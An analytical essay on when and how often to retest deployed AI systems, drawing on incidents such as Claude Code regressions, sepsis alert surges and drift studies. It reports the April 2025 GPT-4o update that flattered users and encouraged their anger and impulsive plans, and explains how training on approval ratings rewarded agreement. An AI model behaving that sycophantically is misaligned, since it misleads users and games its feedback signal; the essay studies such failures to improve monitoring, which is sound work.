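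The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. A benchmark that starts a fresh session for each task would miss this kind of bug no matter how often it was run.

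The instruction to write shorter answers also passed several weeks of tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. A tester would need about 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate from 80% to 77%, for example. Fewer tasks would be enough if both versions ran on the same ones and tended to fail on the same ones.

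An endpoint tracker would have missed all three problems, because the models behind the API had not changed. The refund shop would miss similar problems if it tracked only its provider's endpoint. To catch them, it would have to run test conversations through its complete agent, including some that a customer resumes after a long break.

An annual audit would have had about a 13% chance of falling between 4 March and 20 April, and it too would have had to include an idle session to find the deletion bug. A test after each change would have been more useful. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to give any change that might reduce quality a longer trial period and a gradual release. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version, since the internal version had behaved differently.

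### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic for a few days. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Over the weekend it monitored early use, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it started returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

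OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much weight on short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates this short account to 29 April. OpenAI's fuller account, from 2 May, describes the decision to release the update. Offline evaluations, which test a model without real users, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable test results, despite the testers' impressions.

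The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a training signal. A model that learned to win approval by agreeing with people would tend to do well in both training and the test, so a larger test with the same measures would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

The case also shows why testing each change on its own isn't enough. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment.

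An audit of GPT-4o's behaviour on a random day would have had about a 1% chance of testing the faulty version. OpenAI had also released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so an annual test would usually describe a version no longer in use. But an annual audit of the company's procedures might have helped. OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy, and an auditor who compared them with the list of release tests could have noticed that there was no test for it.

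Running the existing tests weekly would have missed the fault for the same reason the release tests did. A sycophancy test before release, with a limit OpenAI had set in advance, would have been better. OpenAI has since said it will add such a test and will block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try certain updates before release.

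### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model stayed the same in spring 2020 even though the patients changed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after COVID-19 reached four health systems. The table gives the daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined, with at most one alert per patient per day.

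| Week | Patients | Alerts | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week later | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks later | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks later | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 4 weeks later | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

The University of Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported that there were too many.

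The share of patients with an alert rose partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which kept healthier patients away. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would still have risen to 14.4%. But the number of alerts also rose, by 43%, so nurses had more of them to deal with.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether it had declined. The share of alerts that are correct may even rise when more patients are seriously ill, as in the earlier outbreak example. The researchers point out that accurate alerts can still be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals' procedures for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19.

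A simple monitor would probably have detected the change before the nurses' complaints led to a pause. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A limit of 10%, checked at the end of each week, would have triggered a review two weeks after the first case. A limit on the number of alerts would have triggered one about a week later, because falling patient numbers initially hid the rise. These calculations use the hospitals' combined data. A single hospital's figures would vary more, and the smaller hospitals in the study did not all follow the same pattern.

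This monitor needs only counts of alerts and patients, not labels. An evaluation from 2019 could not have shown the problem. Weekly tests on stored patient records could not have shown it either, because the same model would have produced the same alerts for those records. The next annual evaluation might have come months after the nurses complained.

### Chest X-rays with stable accuracy

A hospital that regularly measures a model's accuracy may still not notice that its patients have changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem using 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken between 2016 and 2020. The researchers replayed the images in date order through a classifier for 14 kinds of abnormality, as if monitoring it at the time.

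The arrival of COVID-19 was obvious to radiologists, but the classifier's average AUROC (here, how well it ranks abnormal images above normal ones) stayed about the same. A separate test, which needed no diagnoses, compared the images and the classifier's outputs from two periods and detected the change after a delay.

Sample size partly caused that delay. The researchers compared samples of 500 X-rays from periods a month apart. When the pandemic kept other patients away, they had to extend the period to reach 500, which slowed the monitor. In another experiment, they artificially increased the proportion of men. They never detected the change with 500 X-rays per sample. With 4,000, which a small clinic might need months to collect, they detected it only after replacing 40% of the sample with X-rays of men.

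The test's sensitivity also depended on the age of the added patients. An artificial 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger it, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A hospital would have to check such a monitor separately for each group it wants to protect.

The experiment shows that accuracy tracking missed a shift, but not that patients were harmed. AUROC may have stayed stable simply because the classifier could handle the new images. A warning would still be useful for two reasons. First, a classifier with no category for a new disease may label an affected lung normal, and its results for the old categories would not reveal the error. Second, if a hospital always checks the classifier on the same mix of men and women, the results will not reflect the effect of a change in its real patients. The stored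 questions in the customer-service example had the same limitation.

As in the *WATCH* experiments, though, a harmless change can trigger such a warning. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) changed the internal representations of two chest X-ray classifiers without changing their outputs. A monitor on those representations raised an alarm in all six cases, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. Under 30 changes to the images, such as blur or lower contrast, the representation monitor raised an alarm 97% of the time and the output monitor 52%. Neither of the two representation signals predicted an increase in the classifiers' errors better than assuming the average increase, whereas three signals based on outputs did. But the changes were artificial, and neither classifier met the researchers' minimum standard of accuracy on the dataset.

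### How often anyone monitors medical AI

In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' health risks (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing such devices after release.

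The evidence on how many of these systems are monitored is indirect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), however, analyses a 2024 survey in which 58.1% of hospitals, apparently counting only those that use machine learning, said they evaluated and monitored models after introducing them.

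Both figures can be right, since a hospital may monitor a tool that its manufacturer had no plan to monitor. The survey figure is also self-reported and does not measure how often a hospital tests or what it would do about a bad result. A hospital that reviews one model once a year might answer yes.

Few AI-enabled medical devices appear in public safety reports. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) found adverse event reports for only 36 of 691 devices cleared by July 2023. The 489 reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched a US database and notices from 18 European countries for 903 devices authorised by August 2024, and found no report in either source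 for 826 of them.

Recalls suggest that the databases miss many problems, so the small number of reports may not mean that the devices work well. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and 22 of those 43 had no report. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because no one has to report one.

The median recall came 458 days after authorisation, so an annual evaluation would have preceded at least half of the recalls. The figures do not show when each fault began or whether an evaluation would have found it. Many recalls had nothing to do with drift. Of the 113 recalls Lin and colleagues counted, 85 were for software issues, including lost scans and slow starts.

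Monitoring patients' outcomes is also difficult because few devices have a baseline. Of 1,357 AI devices, only three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool's benefit to patients has declined would usually have to establish first that the tool had benefited them.

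### Why organisations missed the failures

The table sorts the live incidents by what delayed correction. It leaves out the X-ray study, which replayed old images and did not establish harm. Times run from the start of the change to the first fix, rollback or pause.

| Incident | Reason for the delay | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: routing | Tests too insensitive, and complaints understood late | 30 days |
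| Claude: output corruption | No test for the harm | 8 days |
| Claude: token selection | Tests too insensitive | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Signal seen and overruled | 34 days |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | No test for the harm | 15 days |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | Tests too insensitive | 4 days |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | No test for the harm, and testers' doubts overruled | About 3 days |
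| Epic Sepsis Model: more alerts | Signal seen late | 3 to 4 weeks |

Some of these labels are debatable. The tests for shorter answers, for instance, may have covered the wrong tasks instead of being too small.

More frequent testing would clearly have helped with the sepsis alerts, because the relevant number was easy to count and moved well outside its normal range. It would have helped with the routing bug only after the bug had spread, or if Anthropic had tested its servers separately. It would not have helped where the organisation had no test for the harm. Where decision-makers saw the signal and overruled it, they needed to have agreed on a limit before seeing the results. A sequential test has the same weakness, because it controls false alarms but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a real one.

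These incidents are a biased sample and cannot show how often monitoring works. Seven of the eight come from two companies that chose to publish an account after many users had complained. A company has little reason to write a postmortem about a fault its tests caught before customers noticed, and the lack of such cases makes monitoring look worse than it is. The sample also excludes failures that nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect.

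Harms that people can see for themselves, such as a foolish compliment or a Thai word in an English sentence, are also overrepresented among the known cases. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for generative AI in medicine. They would help the venture fund even less, since a founder who receives less money because of her university sees only her own offer and has no reason to suspect the model.

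## Choosing when to test again

No single testing frequency would have suited the sepsis alerts, Claude Code and GPT-4o. An organisation that practises continuous validation has to decide how often to run each check and which events should trigger it early.

### Four kinds of repeated testing

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate and for how long. It separates four activities.

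| Activity | When it happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When evidence or permission to operate expires | Whether both are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | Usually daily to monthly, sometimes in near real time | Whether a signal has crossed a limit set beforehand |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and monitors work when something fails |
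| Event-triggered reassessment | After a change, an incident, an alarm or an extension of the system's powers | Whether particular evidence still holds |

In a scheduled challenge, or drill, testers cause a failure on purpose. The refund shop could make its agent request a refund above the limit in the testbed, then check that the payment tool blocks it and that the alarm reaches someone. Without drills, a monitor that has raised no alarm all year could be working or broken. Drills are better at exposing a broken alarm than at proving one reliable, because even ten successes in ten drills are consistent with a true success rate of only 69%.

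R-BED assigns each possible harm to one of four tiers. The tier depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it could affect, how well tested the safeguards are, how recent the evidence is and how quickly someone would notice a failure. In the top tier, software checks the signals daily, a person reviews them weekly, testers challenge the safeguards monthly, and permission to operate lapses after 90 days at most. In the lowest tier, the signal checks are monthly, the human review and safeguard challenges are annual, and permission can last up to a year.

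Under R-BED, a sepsis alert tool would be in the top tier unless the hospital had measured how well its safeguards work and shown that staff would notice a failure before it harmed patients. Even then, it would be in the second tier, where permission lasts at most 180 days, so an annual audit alone would never be enough.

All these intervals are proposals without empirical support. Srivastava, an independent researcher, calls them illustrative defaults and has tested the method only on an invented example. One of his seven untested hypotheses is that setting priorities by tier prevents more harm than spreading the same monitoring budget evenly.

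### How much to repeat after a change

Rerunning every test after every change would be wasteful. In R-BED, each stored result lists the parts of the system it depends on and how strongly. The response to a change then depends on the size of the change.

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | The result no longer counts |
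| Relevant | No action | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No action | No action | Review |

Srivastava's invented example is also a refund agent. In it, a major model change cancels the earlier result on refunds above the limit and requires testing again whether the agent can reveal other customers' data. The change does not affect a drill that measures how quickly someone detects a problem.

The table saves work only if someone has listed the right dependencies and judged the size of the change correctly. Anthropic edited a system prompt to tell Claude to keep its answers short. The edit was small, so a team might well have called it a patch. If the team had also listed the prompt as merely relevant to the coding tests, R-BED would have required no action, even though the edit made the models' code worse.

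Brundage and colleagues face the same difficulty in their proposal for "live certification". Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and would stop being valid when any of these changed materially. Aviation authorities already require organisations to have their approvals amended after some changes. But AI systems change much more often, and auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's capabilities should trigger a new audit. Brundage and colleagues think their two highest levels of assurance, which include this kind of certificate, are not yet feasible.

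Under one proposal, a claim needs more frequent checks if its subject changes quickly, the risk is high, or the evidence is uncertain.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) measures such a change over several years, which few studies do. It covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where analysts search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. The gender gap in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell, whose organisation Eticas carries out such audits, argues for monitoring fairness while a system is in use as well as auditing the whole hiring process.

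These figures support repeating an audit, but not necessarily every week. If the gap narrowed steadily, it moved by about one percentage point a year, and annual measurements would have tracked it well. Breaking the results down by salary mattered more than testing often. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women reached the shortlist at only 79% of the men's rate. The agency also kept no record of the candidates the platform left out of its search results, so no schedule of tests could have shown whether the search itself was biased.

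### From a requirement to a conformity status

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is a technical specification from one of the three standards organisations that the European Union recognises. It describes how a provider can turn a legal requirement into a number that software checks automatically. One of its examples is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and might reveal their personal data. The provider takes the following steps:

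1. It collects the requirements that apply to the system in a single document. Where they conflict, binding law takes precedence over standards, and standards over company policy. Here the sources are EU data protection law and the AI Act.
2. It names the qualities at stake, such as privacy, and the risks to each. The risk here is that names, email addresses or phone numbers appear in summaries or logs.
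3. It writes a measurable requirement and says how often to check it. The assistant must not put readable personal data in its answers or logs, and software checks this every week and whenever the provider deploys a new version.
4. It chooses a metric and a threshold, and justifies the threshold by the system's intended use. At most 0.5% of outputs and log entries may contain personal data.
5. It sets up the measurement. A scanner searches outputs and logs, and the provider keeps the results for 180 days.
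6. It defines the triggers for an assessment. Some are planned, such as a date or an update, and others are reactions to events such as data drift or a security anomaly.
7. Software compares each result with the threshold, stores the evidence and updates the conformity status. In the example, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of entries, so the system is "conformant".

ETSI prescribes no thresholds or frequencies, so the result in the example depends heavily on the provider's choices. The sample report covers a whole month. If the rate were 0.1% in three weeks and 0.9% in the fourth, the monthly average would still be 0.3%, and the system would pass despite a week well above the 0.5% threshold. The threshold also allows for the scanner's false positives, so a rate of 0.3% could mean many real leaks or none. A person would have to check a sample of the flagged entries to find out.

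ETSI's second example is a model that forecasts sales for an online shop. Every day, software compares the current inputs with the training data by calculating the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the share of training data in category i, and qᵢ is the current share. If three product categories made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the training data and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%, the PSI is 0.10 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.24. In the example, the limit is 0.20, and when the index reaches 0.27, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)". The provider then has eight days to retrain the model and adjust how it processes the inputs.

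The PSI has the usual weaknesses of a monitor that checks only inputs. It would be safer to check recent forecasts when its alarm goes off, and to retrain only if they have become less accurate.

ETSI offers two ways to assess the report that the software produces. In self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the status itself. In third-party assessment, an outside body examines the report and the underlying evidence, possibly through an automatic connection. A certification body can use the results of either assessment to issue a "living certificate", which it can renew or revoke as new data arrive.

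In both cases, the provider chooses the metrics and runs the measurements. An outside auditor may have to approve those choices, but if it sees only the provider's data, it can miss failures that the provider never measured. The auditor can reduce this risk by running some of its own tests on the system.

### What regulators and voluntary codes require

When ETSI (2026) announced the specification, it described audits at a single point in time as no longer sufficient. But the specification states that the AI Act does not require its method. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them under a written plan after they go on the market, but it does not set how often. The compliance deadline has also moved. Galdón-Clavell notes that providers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027. Providers of high-risk systems built into regulated products,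 including many medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific, but companies sign it voluntarily. Under the July 2025 version, signatories update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. They must update a report sooner if something seriously undermines its conclusions. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (2026) proposes using ETSI's method for these developers' legal duties too.

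US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026. According to Srivastava, it excludes generative AI and AI agents. A bank that follows the guidance for its credit-scoring model would have to decide for itself how often to test its chatbot.

Medical device manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the changes they intend to make to a device, how they will test them and what effects they could have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. It therefore tests when it changes the device instead of on fixed dates. The plan does not cover changes in the patient population, so hospitals still need to monitor the device in use.

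### A schedule for a hospital

Suppose a hospital with 400 inpatients uses a sepsis alert tool that runs on the vendor's servers. The tool normally generates alerts for 9.4% of patients a day, the pre-COVID-19 rate in the sepsis study. The table shows one possible schedule for retesting it, with illustrative limits.

| Activity | Check | Alarm | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, nightly | The tool scores 500 stored patient records | Any score differs from the baseline | Head of clinical IT | Ask the vendor what changed and start a full test |
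| Monitoring, weekly | Share of patients with an alert | Above 12% or below 6% | Lead sepsis nurse | Review 50 recent cases within two days, and pause the alerts if nurses cannot keep up |
| Monitoring, weekly | Ages of new patients | PSI above 0.20 | Data analyst | Check the tool's results for the age groups that have grown |
| Monitoring, monthly | Doctors count sepsis cases that had no alert | A sequential test reaches its threshold | Medical director | Have nurses screen all patients by hand until the cause is known |
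| Challenge, quarterly | Invented patients with signs of sepsis, and a simulated outage | A nurse does not receive the alert or outage warning within 15 minutes | Patient safety officer | Repair the fault and repeat the drill |
| Event-triggered reassessment | Full test on recent cases after an update, a serious incident or the opening of a new ward | A result is outside its limit | Medical director | Return to the old version or suspend the tool |
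| Calendar review, every six months | Full test and review of all limits | Permission to use the tool is about to expire | AI committee | Renew, restrict or withdraw permission |

The earlier calculation for all 24 hospitals used a limit of 10% for the share of patients with an alert, which would be too tight for a single hospital. With 2,800 daily patient counts a week, the weekly share would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points if the counts were independent. But the same patient is counted on several days. If patients stay five days and keep the same alert status, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points. A 10% limit would then cause between 7 and 16 false alarms a year, while a 12% limit would cause about one at most. In the combined figures for spring 2020, the alarm would have come just one week later with a 12% limit than with a 10% limit.

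ETSI's daily PSI check would also need adjusting. If the hospital admits 80 patients a day and sorts them into ten equally common age groups, chance alone would push the index above 0.20 about two dozen times a year. With a full week's admissions, this would almost never happen.

The monthly case review is slower but measures harm more directly. Suppose the tool normally misses 30% of sepsis cases, and the hospital has 40 cases a month. If the share of missed cases rises to 45%, a sequential test with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm needs about 60 cases, or roughly six weeks, to detect the change. An annual evaluation would detect it after six months on average.

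Each alarm has one owner, who needs the authority to take the action in the last column. The hospital should agree on both the limits and these actions before it sees any results.

### A vendor that gives no notice

If the vendor never announces its updates, the hospital has to detect them itself. The nightly check works well for this tool because a fixed scoring model always gives the same record the same score. Any difference shows that the vendor has changed something. A tool based on a language model would need one of the endpoint detectors instead, because its answers to the same input vary.

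The check can still miss a change that affects few patients. If an update changes the scores of one patient in 100, the 500 stored records have a more than 99% chance of revealing it, but the chance falls to 39% if the update affects one patient in 1,000. The hospital can add records from small groups that it particularly wants to protect, such as pregnant patients.

After an alarm, the hospital knows that the tool has changed but not by how much. It should treat the change as major until the vendor explains it or the full test shows otherwise. A change that the nightly check misses can go unnoticed until the next six-monthly full test. If the full test can detect the change, the average delay is about three months, compared with six under an annual evaluation.

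ETSI's method lets a provider query its suppliers' test results automatically. This would help only if the vendor cooperated. TalentClue's vendor gave neither the employment agency nor the auditor its matching rules or any fairness results. The hospital could demand a contract that gives it advance notice of new versions and the right to keep the old one for a few weeks. If the vendor refuses, the hospital needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the tool, such as screening by nurses, and should practise it in the quarterly drill.

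### A system that learns during use

Now suppose the tool retrains itself every night on data from the hospital's latest patients. A rule that requires a test after each update no longer works, because the tool has no updates in the usual sense. ETSI's method calls for an assessment whenever the provider deploys a new model. Applied literally, this would mean a full assessment every night, or none if nobody counted the nightly changes as deployments.

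R-BED has a similar gap. Each nightly change might count as a patch, and a patch never requires more than a review, but many patches can add up to a major change. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model this and advises organisations to set a limit on accumulated change.

The hospital can apply such a limit by comparing each night's alerts on its stored records with those from the last full test. Suppose the tool changes its decision on one of the 500 records every two nights, always on a different record. A comparison with the previous night would never show more than one difference. But after 90 nights, the tool's decisions would differ from those in the last full test on 45 records, or 9%. With a limit of 15 records, the hospital would start a new full test after 30 nights.

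The differences may be improvements, since the tool is supposed to adapt. The full test therefore has to include recent cases with known outcomes. The monthly count of missed cases remains valid, because a sequential test doesn't assume that the system stays the same.

A tool that learns from the hospital's own records may also learn to ignore patients like those its alerts have helped. If an alert leads nurses to treat a patient early and she never develops sepsis, her record makes the alert look false. Records from before the hospital introduced the tool can help reveal this problem, because alerts could not have influenced those patients' treatment.

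A simpler option would be to let the tool learn in the background and release a new version once a month, after a full test. The hospital could then use the same schedule as for any other tool, and a manufacturer could describe the monthly updates in a change control plan. But the tool would adapt to an outbreak up to a month late. If the hospital prefers nightly learning, it should ask the vendor to save a copy of the model each night. Then, if a faulty laboratory connection feeds the tool wrong values for a week, the vendor can restore the last version from before the fault.

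## Cost and coverage

The hospital's schedule would take up time from nurses, doctors and analysts every week. The fourth premise of the argument for continuous validation is that finding out earlier is worth such costs. That depends on how much harm an earlier warning prevents and on what else the hospital could have learned with the same money.

### How long a harmful change lasts

When a system gets worse, the people who rely on it are exposed to the fault until someone corrects it:

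exposure = wait for the next test + time to detect + time to respond.

If an organisation tests every T months and a change is equally likely at any time, the average wait before the next test is T/2, or six months for annual tests and about 15 days for monthly ones. Weekly tests would shorten the wait by another 12 days, and daily tests by three more. If the organisation then needs three months to find another supplier, testing more often than monthly makes little difference.

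Average exposure can be misleading if changes follow a fixed schedule. If a vendor releases a new version every January and a customer audits every December, the customer is exposed to an untested version for 11 months. If the vendor announces its releases, the customer can avoid much of this exposure without testing every month by starting a test at each announcement.

### One budget, two schedules

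Suppose the refund shop can pay for 12,000 graded runs a year and splits them equally among 12 harms. A single annual evaluation would give it 1,000 runs per harm, while monthly testing would give it about 83 per harm each month.

Even if every run passes, the true failure rate may not be zero. The highest failure rate p compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, this is roughly p = 3/n. This upper limit is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean runs and about 3.6% after 83.

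Over a year, the monthly runs add up to nearly 1,000, so pooling them brings the bound back to 0.3%. But that bound applies to the average rate over the year, which equals the current rate only if nothing has changed. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes for 11 months and then fails 3% of the time. There is an 8% chance that all 83 runs in the twelfth month still pass, in which case the shop would report a failure rate below 0.3% when the current rate was 3%.

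Both bounds also assume independent runs. If the 1,000 runs consist of 200 tasks repeated five times, and each task either always passes or always fails, the shop has learned about only 200 cases, so the bound is 1.5%.

A moderate change also takes longer to detect with small rounds. The table shows the average time until an alarm if the failure rate for one harm rises from 1% at a random moment. The annual figures assume a single test at the 5% level. The monthly figures assume a sequential test that starts when the change happens and uses the best bet for the new rate.

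| New failure rate | Annual round of 1,000 runs | Monthly rounds of 83 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 months | 10 months |
| 3% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5% | 6 months | 1 month |
| 20% | 6 months | Half a month |

The annual test has about a 15% chance of missing a rise in the failure rate to 2% the first time, which adds two months to the average detection time. It still detects a doubled failure rate slightly sooner than monthly testing on the same budget, but monthly testing detects larger increases much sooner.

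The shop could instead use 3,000 runs for each of the two most serious harms and 600 for each of the other ten. This would lower the bound to 0.1% for the two most serious harms and raise it to 0.5% for the rest.

Neither schedule can rule out very rare failures. The shop needs about 30,000 clean runs, two and a half times its annual budget, to show that a single harm happens less than once in 10,000 conversations. If one run fails, the shop needs about 47,000 in total. Covering all 12 harms would take at least 30 years at the current budget, and the agent would change in that time. For failures this rare, a fixed limit in the payment tool or tasks designed to provoke the failure would help more than additional ordinary runs.

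### What the runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. At that price, 12,000 runs would cost about $22,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses data from the same leaderboard, puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800.

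These averages hide large differences between agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running an agent once through all 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark, costs between $0.31 and $180, depending on the agent. LangWatch's *Cost per successful task* gives an even wider range for long tasks on which some models write over 100,000 tokens. LangWatch sells monitoring tools, but it takes these figures from a leaderboard.

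| Type of run | Cost per run | Cost of 12,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | $0.006 to $3.60 | $74 to $43,000 |
| Average over nine agent benchmarks | $1.84 | $22,000 |
| Long tasks, as relayed by LangWatch | $0.04 to $31 | $480 to $370,000 |

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that reported or sampled costs may differ from the cost of a whole benchmark, because an agent repeats some steps more often on some tasks than on others. Grading can cost more than the run. In PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, running the model cost about $400 per attempt. According to Hugging Face, a cheap judge cost $66 per paper, while a stronger one would have cost about $830.

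Running every task eight times would raise the cost of the nine-benchmark study from $40,000 to about $320,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass through one programming benchmark at over $2,200 for its most expensive model and concludes that many practitioners cannot afford frequent evaluation.

Researchers have found ways to make evaluation cheaper, but these suit comparing models better than testing safety. For question-and-answer benchmarks, evaluators can cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5, which comes from keeping only tasks that agents have passed 30% to 70% of the time. The refund shop would lose most of its tests that way, because its agent should pass nearly all of them. *EarlyEval* predicts the outcome of a run and stops it early, which preserves overall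 pass rates on its benchmarks. But a run that stops early cannot show whether the agent would have paid a forbidden refund in its last message.

### Why cheaper models may not make testing cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price then available. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

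The cost of running a benchmark can rise while the price of computing falls, because better models do more computing on each task. If the price of computing falls to a tenth but the best model uses a hundred times as much, the bill is ten times as high. Across all the models in the study, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives earlier figures that show the same effect. The testing company Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 models that reason before answering, or about $430 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 others, or less than $30 each.

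The evidence is weakest for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that involves software engineering. The study has just 21 price points for it, and the 90% interval for the yearly change in the price of achieving a given score runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

If the refund shop keeps the same model, each repeated test should cost about the same all year, because Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in which a developer changed the token price of an existing closed model. The shop could save money by switching to a newer model that is equally good and cheaper. An outside evaluator who tests the most capable models doesn't have that option.

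### Auditors, experts and staff

Labor often costs more than computing. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level of assurance they define, and $1 million or more at the second. At the two highest levels, which include continuous access, the cost could be several million dollars a year. They call these estimates loose and very uncertain.

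An audit of a single hiring tool is much cheaper. Langley (2026), who sells these audits, quotes $1,950 for one tool under New York's Local Law 144 in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* and says that large firms commonly charge five figures for complex cases. The two sets of prices are for very different services, since a bias audit of one tool does not examine a company's security or how it decides to release a model.

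Even the lowest level of assurance includes some red-teaming, in which experts try to make the system fail. Its price depends mainly on their time. Five specialists working for four weeks at an assumed $1,000 a day each would cost $100,000, or $1.2 million a year if they did it every month.

An audit also takes up the audited company's staff time. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that managers must negotiate the terms, employees sit through interviews, and lawyers may have to oversee which documents reviewers see. Some of this work takes as long for a narrow review as for a broad one, so it burdens small companies most.

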